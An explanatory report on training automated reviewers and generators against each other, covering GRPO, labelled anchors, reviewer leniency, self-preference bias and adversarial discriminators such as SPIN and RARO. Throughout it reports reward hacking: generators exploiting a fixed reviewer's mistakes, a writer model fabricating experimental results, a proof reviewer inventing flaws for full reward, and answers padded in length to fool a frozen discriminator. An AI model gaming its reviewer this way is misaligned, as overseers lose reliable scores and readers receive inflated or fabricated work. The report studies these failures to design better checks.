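# Training automated reviewers to reject the outputs of earlier generators, and how generators and reviewers adapt to each other

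## Background: how an automated reviewer steers a generator

An automated reviewer is a program, now usually a large language model with some instructions and code around it, that judges the work of another program, the generator. The work may be a scientific paper, a mathematical proof, software or any other text. Developers connect the two in a loop. The generator produces a paper, the reviewer accepts or rejects it, and the verdict helps determine how the generator changes. After many rounds, the generator produces more of what the reviewer accepts. Whether its papers also get better depends on how closely the verdicts track quality, and on whether they still do once the generator starts adapting to them.

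### One paper, one round

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs this loop on machine-learning papers. In each round, one version of the generator, a "writer" running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, receives the title and abstract of a real conference submission and drafts a full paper. A reviewer running on the same model is then instructed to read the draft as a submission to a top venue and return a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision. The search uses only the decision, which adds one success ("Accept") or one failure ("Reject") to the record of the version that wrote the draft.

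The system keeps an archive of many versions of the writer and repeatedly picks one to copy and edit. It favours versions with a high acceptance rate, and it includes their descendants' results in that rate because a version's own score is a poor predictor of what later edits to it will achieve. A language model edits the copy, for instance by changing the writer's instructions or the code that cleans up its output, and the new version joins the archive. Each verdict slightly changes the odds that the writer behind the paper will be copied and edited, but leaves the paper itself unchanged. The reviewer stays fixed while these verdicts accumulate, so all versions face the same standard.

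### Changing the weights, or changing the prompts and code

The writer in this example improves although its language model never changes. The more familiar method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The weights are the billions of numbers that store what the model has learned and determine how it turns an input into an output.

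A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same prompt several times, and a reviewer scores each answer. The method then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a generator drafts four papers from one abstract and the reviewer accepts one of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the accepted draft gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If the reviewer accepts or rejects all four, every advantage is zero and the generator learns almost nothing from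 the round, as *RePO* (2025) points out. GRPO therefore needs a reviewer that still scores some drafts higher than others.

Researchers have trained paper-writing models in roughly this way. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, a model that writes manuscripts and is rewarded by a second model, CycleReviewer, which was trained to imitate human review scores. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train both a proof generator and its reviewer in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians first scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reviewer's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's. The reviewer's scores then became the generator's reward.

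The other route is to search over an agent's prompts and code while keeping the weights fixed. An agent is a language model together with the program around it, which includes its instructions, its tools, and the code that decides the order of steps. Reviewers can also be improved this way. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) used a language model to rewrite a reviewer's program over 100 iterations. On papers not used in the search, the share of verdicts matching the real conference decisions rose from zero to a median of 71% across five runs. The first version scored zero because it failed to put its answer in the required format, so the rise exaggerates the gain. A hand-designed reviewer scored 63%, which is within the median's 59–75% confidence interval. Over the iterations, the program went from telling the model to be "rigorous" to giving it checklists and explicit decision rules.

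*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two routes directly. In its method, a language model reads the record of several attempts at a task, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. Over six tasks, including mathematics and question answering, this method beat GRPO by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The comparison used a small model and no paper-writing tasks, so it doesn't establish that search is better in general. Search also works on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot alter. In this report, "training" covers both routes, for generators and reviewers alike, because the reward serves the same purpose in each.

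### Why papers need a reviewer when code has tests

A developer who wants better code can run it against a suite of tests and count the passes, but papers have no equivalent. As Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues put it in a plain-language account of their work, "No script tells you whether prose is well-written." *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes AI agents that ran psychology studies and wrote them up. Its team knew of no objective test for a manuscript, so they used structured review by experts. Expert review is feasible for three manuscripts but hardly feasible inside a search, where Iacob and colleagues budgeted 12,288 evaluations of writers and reviewers for a single run.

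Proofs in ordinary language fall somewhere in between. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, but Shao and colleagues note that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that many theorems have no numerical answer to compare.

### Where trusted labels come from

Even if nobody can test a paper automatically, researchers can test an automated reviewer against decisions people have already made. ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, use a public website called OpenReview, from which researchers can collect past submissions and the decisions on them. These decisions serve as labels that researchers can compare with the reviewer's verdicts. A paper that a generator has just written has no such label.

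Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, assembled a collection of this kind from OpenReview and left out the authors' names to avoid giving away the outcome. Iacob and colleagues used it as their ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. Every reviewer is tested on this set, so a new reviewer's score can be compared with an old one's.

Labelled examples have to serve several purposes, and researchers keep them apart:

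- Training data are the examples that a system may learn from. In the Red Queen experiments, the model that edits the agents could look up results only on these.
- Validation data decide between candidates. The anchor that determines which reviewer wins belongs here.
- Held-out data, also called test data, play no part until the search is over, and then measure the winner.

The Red Queen team drew 100 papers for each of the three sets, half of them accepted and half rejected. Keeping the validation and test sets separate matters because the candidate that scores best out of many on 100 papers was probably partly lucky, so its validation score overstates its quality. Zhang and colleagues added validation data specifically for their automated judges, which they considered more likely to overfit (fit the training examples instead of the task). Some systems do break the separation in practice.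 In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) examined two programs that conduct research automatically and found that both chose which experiments to report partly by performance on held-out data. They regard this as equivalent to p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and publishing the one that worked.

"Trusted" does not mean "correct" here, since conference decisions vary with the tastes of whoever reviews the paper. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their reviewers learn to reproduce human decisions, not that the reviews are good. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate some 23,000 individual criticisms, about 62% from human reviews and the rest machine-written. GPT-5.4 rated 45% of them as resting on wrong or uncertain premises, and its ratings agreed with those of three human experts about as well as the experts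 agreed with one another. *PaperCritic* therefore used GRPO to reward a reviewer for raising sound, substantial objections to a paper's main claims, instead of training it to imitate whole reviews. The reward did not cover how interesting or clear the paper was.

### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can accept bad work, or it can reject good work. Statisticians call the first error a false positive and the second a false negative. A single accuracy figure hides which of them a reviewer tends to make. Take 100 papers, 50 good and 50 bad, and two reviewers:

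| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted | 45 | 25 |
| Good papers rejected | 5 | 25 |
| Bad papers accepted | 25 | 5 |
| Bad papers rejected | 25 | 45 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 |

Accuracy on a balanced anchor can be a poor guide to accuracy on a generator's actual output. The lenient and strict reviewers are both right 70% of the time on the balanced anchor. But if a weak generator writes 90 bad papers for every 10 good ones, then at the same error rates the lenient reviewer judges 54 of those 100 papers correctly and the strict one judges 86 correctly.

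The two reviewers also affect the generator's training differently. The lenient reviewer rewards half of all bad papers. The strict reviewer rewards few bad papers, but it also rejects half of the good ones, so a generator that rarely writes a good paper may receive too few acceptances to learn from.

A real comparison produced nearly the same mirror image. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) tested an automated reviewer that merges five machine-written reviews into one decision. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected, where "good" means that the conference accepted the paper. The automated reviewer scored 66% on ICLR papers from 2025, and human reviewers had scored the same in a NeurIPS experiment on the consistency of reviewing. But the human reviewers accepted 17% of the bad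 papers and rejected 52% of the good ones, while the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the bad and rejected 17% of the good. The comparison is loose because the two sets of papers were different. Still, a generator trained against this automated reviewer would be dealing with a reviewer like the one in the lenient column of the table.

### When the generator learns the reviewer's mistakes

A wrong acceptance in ordinary peer review is a single mistake, but when the reviewer's decisions steer a generator, it also rewards whatever earned the acceptance and makes it more common. The result is called reward hacking, meaning that the measured score rises without the improvement it was supposed to reflect. This can happen without any intention on the generator's part. Iacob and colleagues compare such a system to a student who studies only for one particular exam. Suppose 40% of one writer's papers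 are good and only 10% of another's are, but the second writes so fluently that the lenient reviewer accepts 70% of its bad papers instead of the usual 50%. If the reviewer accepts 90% of good papers from either writer, it accepts 66% of the first writer's papers and 72% of the second's, so selection on acceptance alone will favour the second.

Papers leave much room for this because a manuscript reveals little about how the work was done. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor to detect methodological flaws such as leaked test data or selective reporting. With the manuscript alone, it was right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% when it also had the code and the logs of the research process.

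Reviewers can hack their rewards too. Shao and colleagues noticed that their proof reviewer could earn full reward for reviewing a flawed proof by giving the proof the right score but inventing the flaws. They trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed, and made its assessment part of the reviewer's reward. The average quality of the reviewer's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, but the same model that supplied the reward also measured this gain.

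### Testing a reviewer twice

One remedy is to change the reviewer as the generator changes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an iterative version of GRPO that retrains the reward model on the generator's latest answers, with 10% older data mixed in. It is hard to know whether a new reviewer is better than the old one. Comparing them on papers with trusted labels helps, but past conference submissions were mostly written by people, so a reviewer can do well on them and still accept the papers that a generator has learned to write.

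Each new reviewer is therefore tested on both the trusted labels (the anchor) and a collection of papers that earlier generators got past earlier reviewers, which Iacob and colleagues call an adversarial pool. The reviewer earns credit for rejecting papers in the pool. Neither test is enough alone. A reviewer that rejects everything would score 100% on the pool, but only 50% on an anchor split evenly between accept and reject.

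## Why a reviewer that never changes accepts too much generated work

As the generator adapts to a fixed reviewer, the reviewer tends to make more mistakes, and wrong acceptances come to outnumber wrong rejections. This is the drawback of training one good reviewer, checking it against human decisions and never changing it, although doing so would be simpler.

### How selection gathers up errors

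Suppose a reviewer's score equals a paper's real quality plus an error. Across a varied set of human papers, the errors roughly cancel because the reviewer overrates some papers and underrates others. Training a generator on high-scoring drafts upsets this balance. A draft can score highly because it is good or because the reviewer overrates it, and the generator learns from both. Drafts that the reviewer underrates drop out, so the generator doesn't learn what was good about them.

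The effect can be large. Let quality and error vary independently along a bell curve, each with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring draft out of 100 then stands, on average, about 3.5 points above the mean on the reviewer's scale but only about 1.8 points above it in quality. In general:

real share of the gain = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Halving the standard deviation of the error raises the real share from 50% to 80%. The share falls again if the drafts are similar in quality, as drafts from a single generator may well be, because the error then accounts for more of the difference between their scores.

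This calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the errors stay the same size. A reviewer is most reliable on text like its training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys models that supply rewards for mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. It found that many become less reliable when the problems are harder, come from another field or have solutions in an unfamiliar format. This problem is worst in models that output a score without a written critique. Accuracy on a test set may also not predict how well such a model works when it is used to select answers or train a generator.

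Each round of training moves the generator's papers further from the human papers the reviewer learned from, and towards whatever the reviewer overrates. If human authors rarely write that way, the original check on human papers was unlikely to reveal the fault. Ye and colleagues saw this kind of reward hacking when they froze a discriminator and kept training the generator against it.

### CycleResearcher: training a writer on simulated reviews

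CycleResearcher, the paper-writing model mentioned earlier, shows how far a fixed reviewer's scores can drift from human opinion. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (November 2024) first fine-tuned a language model on the human reviews of 4,189 submissions to ICLR 2024. The resulting reviewer, CycleReviewer, simulates several reviews of a paper, from the most critical to the most favourable, and averages their scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

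The writer began as a model fine-tuned on accepted papers. It drafted three papers for each of several thousand reference lists, and CycleReviewer scored them. For each list, training then made the writer more likely to produce text like the highest-scoring draft and less likely to produce text like the lowest-scoring one. The team repeated the process with new drafts, retraining the writer but not the reviewer. To save time, they had the writer fabricate experimental results instead of running experiments.

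Weng and colleagues report that CycleReviewer's error in predicting scores was 26.89% lower than that of individual human reviewers. Since nobody knows a paper's true quality, they measured error against the average score from the paper's other reviewers. Their table lists average errors of 0.92 points for CycleReviewer and 1.16 for a human, a reduction of about 21%. Some of the advantage probably arises because the mean of several simulated opinions fluctuates less than one person's score. CycleReviewer had no advantage in deciding whether to accept or reject papers. It was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an individual human reviewer.

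CycleReviewer gave papers from the smallest of three versions of the writer an average score of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for 955 human preprints and 5.69 for papers that conferences had accepted. The largest version averaged 5.15. Without training on CycleReviewer's preferences, the smallest version averaged 5.12, so its lead over the preprints came from training against the same reviewer that scored the papers.

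A score like this can show that the writer learned to produce papers that CycleReviewer rates more highly. It isn't evidence that the papers' findings are true, because the writer made them up. Other readers would have to judge whether the papers got better or only came to suit the reviewer.

Weng and colleagues had the writer produce 100 papers at a time and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest. This raised the average score to about 7.0, well above that of accepted human papers. Three human experts each read ten papers selected this way and gave them an average score of 4.8, whereas human reviewers had given ICLR 2024 submissions an average of 5.5 and accepted papers 6.4. CycleReviewer therefore scored accepted human papers somewhat lower than people did, but scored the machine-written papers it had selected more than two points higher. The comparison is limited because there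 were only three experts and different people had scored the conference papers. Still, picking the best of 100 papers by an imperfect measure would be expected to inflate the score.

### Whether models overrate their own writing

The generator and the reviewer often run on the same language model, as they do in Iacob and colleagues' main experiments on papers. If models rate their own writing too highly, such a reviewer will overrate the generator's work from the start.

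Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. The models disproportionately favoured their own summaries over those by other models and by people. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own text, their self-preference rose and fell with that ability. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove it. Some of the preference might also have been deserved, since there is no single correct summary to judge against.

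*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) measured how much of a model's preference for its own answers is justified, using mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answer. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were mostly right to do so. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it in 86% of cases. A preference for correct answers does no harm in a training loop, but the loop also needs the judge to reject wrong answers, and this judge usually failed to do so when the wrong answer was its own.

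Even this second figure may not reflect favouritism, because a model that cannot solve a problem may be unable to spot a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the judge's preference for the other model's wrong answers. When they repeated Panickssery and colleagues' summary tests, they found no excess self-preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Some bias remained, especially in larger models answering factual questions. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points more than it favoured other models' wrong answers.

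The generator gains from a wrong acceptance whichever explanation is right, but the remedy depends on the explanation. A reviewer built on another model would remove favouritism, but it would help with undetected errors only if it could detect what the first model missed.

Another possible remedy is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that leaves less room for general impressions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges on rubrics and found that the bias persisted even where a program could verify every criterion. They measured it by dividing the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems most ratios were between 1 and 2, but GPT-5's was 20, although its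 verdicts were 97% accurate overall. When the problems were sorted into four groups by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still at least 7 in three of them. On an instruction-following test, the bias was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges.

Rubrics can also include matters of opinion, as those for medical conversations do. On those rubrics, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and a small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11, while the Llama models showed no self-preference. Rubrics still produced much less bias than asking a judge to pick the better of two answers. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias further but did not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not train a generator to test this.

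For whole papers, the evidence points more clearly to general leniency than to favouritism. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared machine and human reviews of ICLR papers and found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, but in only 44 of 192 human ones. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), researchers generated reviews for 60 ICLR 2025 papers written with AI help and 480 written without it. The generated reviews were far more favourable than human reviews to both groups, but no more favourable to the AI-aided papers than to the others. The gap between generated and human reviews was widest for weak papers, including some that the generated reviews would have accepted and people would have rejected. A reviewer this lenient will accept a weak generator's papers even if it has no preference for machine-made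 text.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers scored papers written by AI above matched human papers. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. They chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. These pairs are not typical, because choosing the largest leads tends to pick out the reviewer's mistakes. But training a generator on the reviewer's scores has the same tendency, so the result is more relevant to that training than to ordinary peer review.

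### The same research in different words

A generator could also raise its score by changing how it presents the same research. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 submissions without new experiments. Reviewers built on three models scored each paper before and after. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewer, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The team acknowledges that some edits changed the substance, mostly by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rise therefore can't be attributed to wording alone, though unsupported interpretations shouldn't raise a paper's score either.

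The AI reviewers were lenient even before the rewriting. Those built on GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and those built on Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. The AI reviewers' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement) and more strongly with one another (0.49). A second AI reviewer is therefore a weak check on the first, because both may well share the fault that a generator has learned to exploit.

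Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, ran a larger and more controlled experiment. They used models to produce 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, chosen to cover the whole range of human ratings. Most rewrites changed one of six aspects of presentation in one of two opposite directions. Automatic checks protected features such as citations and code, while the rewriting models were told to preserve methods, results and meaning. Five AI reviewers scored the originals and the rewrites without knowing which version they had.

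Rewrites in one direction raised scores by 0.16 points on average and rewrites in the other lowered them by 0.14, so the overall average change was close to zero. For particular combinations of aspect, rewriting model and reviewer, the average rise was as high as 0.93 points. Low scores also tended to rise and high scores to fall whatever the rewrite did, which may partly be regression to the mean.

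Baumann and colleagues call AI review scores "trivially gameable", while Li and colleagues conclude that rhetoric is not a universal way to game them and sometimes backfires. Their results conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because Baumann and colleagues' rewrites aimed for a higher score, whereas most of Li and colleagues' rewrites changed only one aspect, and half of those changed it in the less favourable direction. When Li and colleagues combined all six changes in the favourable direction, one model's rewrites raised scores by 0.29 points under the standard instructions, and the other's raised them by almost nothing. A second round of rewriting brought the first model's gain to 0.41 points, and a third added little.

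Neither team trained a generator on the scores, so their rewriting models did not learn from one paper to the next what a particular reviewer rewards. A generator trained on the scores does learn this, and it can drop the changes that backfire. Training could therefore produce larger gains than those in these experiments.

Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with stricter instructions, which demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and warned against rewarding presentation. The average score fell by 1.36 points, but the reviewers remained about as sensitive to wording as before. A reviewer given such instructions would reject more papers at first, including good ones, but the generator could still gain about as much from presentation.

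Higher presentation scores from an AI reviewer may not reflect a real improvement. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), two AI reviewers gave higher clarity scores to rewritten paragraphs that human readers found harder to read. A generator trained on such scores could produce less readable text while its clarity scores rose.

Baumann and colleagues want AI reviewers to pass tests of whether they resist manipulation before conferences rely on them. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, agrees that gaming is a serious concern but argues that "there is no non-gameable AI reviewer". She draws on an argument from economics that when an employer cannot observe what matters and rewards something measurable instead, workers shift their effort to the measure. She is writing about human scientists, but the same reasoning applies to a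 training loop. If she is right, a reviewer that passes such a test today may still fail after the generator has trained against it for long enough.

### Why developers might still keep the reviewer fixed

The main advantage of a fixed reviewer is that its scores stay on the same scale. In Li and colleagues' experiment, five reviewers scored the same kinds of rewrite under the same instructions, and their averages ranged from 4.97 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 7.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A developer who switched between those two mid-run could see the writer's average move by 2.7 points even if the papers had not changed. New instructions for the same model also shift the scale, as the 1.36-point drop shows, although they left the ranking of the papers largely intact.

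With a fixed reviewer, a developer can test whether a change to the generator raised its score. CycleResearcher scored 5.12 without the preference training and 5.36 with it, and these scores are comparable only because the same reviewer gave both. Iacob and colleagues warn against comparing acceptance rates between runs that used different reviewers. Their warning covers a run with a fixed reviewer in which the writer's acceptance rate reached 100%.

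Two papers that get a 6 from the same reviewer can differ in quality if one came from an untrained generator and the other from a generator that has adapted to the reviewer. Replacing the reviewer may correct this, but the developer then has to score the old papers again or stop comparing them with the new ones.

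## Rewarding a reviewer for telling generated work from human work

Retraining a reviewer as the generator changes requires new labelled examples, and having experts judge every new batch of papers would be slow and expensive. Developers already know which texts came from the generator and which came from people, so they can use origin as a free label and train the reviewer on that alone. The reviewer receives a reward for telling the two apart, and the generator receives one when the reviewer classifies its text as human work. Researchers call a reviewer trained this way a discriminator.

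### The adversarial game and its rewards

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced this game for producing images. Their discriminator looks at one example at a time and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the example is real. Both models train on the same quantity:

V = average of log D over real examples + average of log(1 − D) over generated examples

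The discriminator outputs D, its estimate of the probability that an example is real. Training the discriminator raises the value function V by moving D towards 1 for real examples and towards 0 for generated ones. Training the generator lowers V, which it can do only by producing examples that receive a higher D. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving in response to the other.

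If the generator stands still, the best possible discriminator follows a simple rule:

D = frequency among real examples ÷ (frequency among real examples + frequency among generated examples)

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 3% of human papers and 9% of generated ones, and the papers are otherwise alike. The best discriminator gives a paper with the phrase a 25% chance of being human and a paper without it about 52%. Using the phrase less often raises the generator's reward, but only until its rate falls to 3%. Below that, the phrase would become a sign of human authorship, and an updated discriminator would reward it. A frozen discriminator would keep penalising the phrase until the generator stopped using it.

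Once generated examples match real ones exactly, D is 1/2 for all of them and the discriminator can only guess, so the generator has nothing left to learn from it. In practice the scores would scatter slightly around 1/2, and because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it would turn tiny random differences into full-sized advantages. A generator that already matched the real examples could then drift away from them by learning from noise. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a perfect match is the game's only optimum, but the proof assumes models of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is trained to its optimum after every change in the generator.

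The generator also gets a weak signal early in training, when its examples are so poor that D is close to 0 for all of them and log(1 − D) hardly changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the generator to raise log D instead, which has the same end point. At D = 0.01, a small shift in the discriminator's log-odds changes log D 99 times as much as it changes log(1 − D). They also warned that a generator trained for too long between discriminator updates may produce nearly the same output whatever its input.

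An image generator can learn from the discriminator how to adjust each pixel. A language model picks words one at a time from a fixed vocabulary, and a word can't be adjusted slightly, so researchers who train language models against a discriminator usually use its score as a reward for reinforcement learning.

### SPIN: separating human answers from the previous version's

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, trained a language model to act as its own discriminator, without reinforcement learning. Their method, SPIN, starts with a model already trained on a set of prompts with good answers. The current model answers 50,000 of these prompts, and a copy of it learns to distinguish the dataset's answers from the current model's. The copy then writes the answers for the next round.

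The copy has no extra output for its verdict. SPIN reads the verdict from the probabilities that the new and old models assign to an answer:

score = λ × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)

gap = score of the dataset's answer − score of the old model's answer

loss = log(1 + e^(−gap))

The constant λ controls how far the model moves in each round. If the new model makes the dataset's answer twice as likely as before and the old model's answer half as likely, the gap is λ log 4. Training the model to separate the two answers also makes it more likely to write like the dataset, so the discriminator can serve directly as the next generator.

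Over four rounds, a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and the last two together added about one. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data added less than one point. The SPIN paper calls the dataset's answers human, but they come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows a model learning to tell a stronger model's answers from its own.

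Later work found that SPIN can make a model worse if it runs for longer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, ran SPIN on another model, Mistral-7B, for five rounds and tested it on ten benchmarks. The average score rose from 48.42 to 49.33 by the third round and then fell to 48.57. They trace the problem to the gap, which is zero when the old model's answer is identical to the dataset's. The loss is then log 2 whatever the new model's weights are, so training doesn't favour the current weights over worse ones. They also found that SPIN could widen the gap while the scores of both kinds of answer fell, provided the old model's answers fell faster, which meant the new model was becoming less likely to write the dataset's answers too.

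The paper's own method, SPACE, scores each answer separately. It trains the model to classify the dataset's answer as real and the old model's answer as generated, instead of only widening the difference between their scores. If the two answers are identical, these two objectives cancel out exactly when the new model gives the answer the same probability as the old one did, so training no longer changes the model. SPACE improved in every round and reached 52.43.

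In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), a largely overlapping team, pointed to a second fault in SPIN. Its score measures how much more likely an answer has become, whereas what a model writes depends on how likely the answer is now. In nearly half of the training examples they examined, the dataset's answer had the higher score but was still less likely than the model's own. Their method, T-SPIN, scores an answer by its current probability. It also trains the model to prefer its recent answers to those it wrote before the first round, which adds a comparison that cannot vanish in the same way. After five rounds, T-SPIN averaged 43.47 on a different set of ten benchmarks, compared with 40.62 for SPIN.

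Removing T-SPIN's comparison to the earliest answers lowered its final score by about 1.7 points, to 41.79. This reduced version did not decline in the later rounds either, even though its gap could still vanish. The vanishing gap may therefore explain less of SPIN's decline than the theory suggests, especially since two long answers will rarely match word for word.

### A frozen discriminator against a live one

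Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) returned to a separate discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In their method, generative adversarial distillation, the stronger model was GPT-5-Chat, and the generators were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator started as a copy of the generator with an added output that gives a single score.

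For each prompt, the generator writes eight answers, and the discriminator scores these along with GPT-5-Chat's answer. The discriminator's loss has the same form as SPIN's and falls as it scores GPT-5-Chat's answer higher relative to the generator's. GRPO then trains the generator, using the discriminator's scores as rewards. Each batch updates both models.

To test whether these continual updates matter, Ye and colleagues also trained a discriminator on the answers of a generator that had finished its initial fine-tuning, froze the discriminator, and used it to train that generator further. After about 300 steps, the generator was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With a discriminator that kept updating, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, and Ye and colleagues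 saw no sign of reward hacking.

The stock phrase from the earlier example suggests why. If GPT-5-Chat's answers tend to be longer or more detailed than the generator's, a discriminator can learn to reward length. This works until the generator's answers are as long as GPT-5-Chat's. A live discriminator can then learn that extra length now indicates generated text, but a frozen one keeps rewarding it.

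However, the largest generator's answers grew during live training from an average of 322 tokens to 439, well above GPT-5-Chat's average. Ye and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. The comparison is good evidence that updating the discriminator delays or reduces this kind of reward hacking, but weaker evidence that updating prevents it.

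The answers improved by outside measures. GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, scored the largest generator at 50.0 before training and 52.1 after. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same GPT-5-Chat answers reached 50.6, and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. In almost all comparisons by human judges, the adversarially trained models won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

These gains depended on keeping the generator and discriminator evenly matched. Before adversarial training began, both models were trained for one pass over the data, the generator to imitate GPT-5-Chat and the discriminator to tell the two models' answers apart. Skipping this step for the 7-billion-parameter generator lowered its score from 50.8 to 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the discriminator separating the answers too easily. Skipping it for the discriminator lowered the generator's score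 to 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Using a discriminator twice the generator's size also did not help.

Comparing answers by the gap between their scores worked better here than classifying each answer separately, while the SPACE experiments found the reverse. The results are compatible because a SPIN score is computed from the model's own writing probabilities, so a general fall in scores makes the model less likely to write good answers. A separate discriminator can lower all its scores by the same amount without affecting the generator, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group.

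### RARO: two answers side by side, and the option of a tie

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a discriminator that explains itself. Their method is called RARO, short for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization. Given a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the generator, the discriminator reasons in words and then names the expert's answer or declares a tie. "Relativistic" means that it judges the answers relative to each other. The rewards are:

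discriminator's reward = 1 if it names the expert's answer, τ₁ if it declares a tie, 0 if it names the generated answer

generator's reward = 1 if the discriminator names the generated answer, τ₂ if it declares a tie, 0 if it names the expert's answer

Both τ₁ and τ₂ lie between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues set τ₁ to 0.55 and τ₂ to 0.6 for mathematics, and lowered τ₁ to 0.5 for poetry.

Ties are meant to solve a problem that Goodfellow and colleagues' theory predicts. Once the generator's answers are as good as the expert's, a discriminator that must choose between them can only guess. Without ties, if the generator writes 16 such answers to a question, about half will earn 1 and the rest 0, and training will reinforce whatever the rewarded answers happen to have in common. If the discriminator declares 16 ties, every answer earns 0.6, every advantage is zero and training leaves the generator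 unchanged. With τ₁ at 0.55, a tie is the discriminator's best choice whenever its chance of picking the expert's answer is below 55%. In the mathematics experiments, the discriminator settled at declaring a tie in about 70% of cases after about 150 steps.

The size of τ₂ also matters. When a generated answer to a mathematics problem matches the expert's, the discriminator has little basis for choosing between them, so the generator can expect a tie, which gives a reward of τ₂ = 0.6. A wrong answer receives a reward of 1 whenever the discriminator mistakes it for the expert's. Leaving aside ties on wrong answers, training therefore favours correct answers even if the discriminator is wrong quite often, as long as it mistakes fewer than 60% of wrong answers for the expert's.

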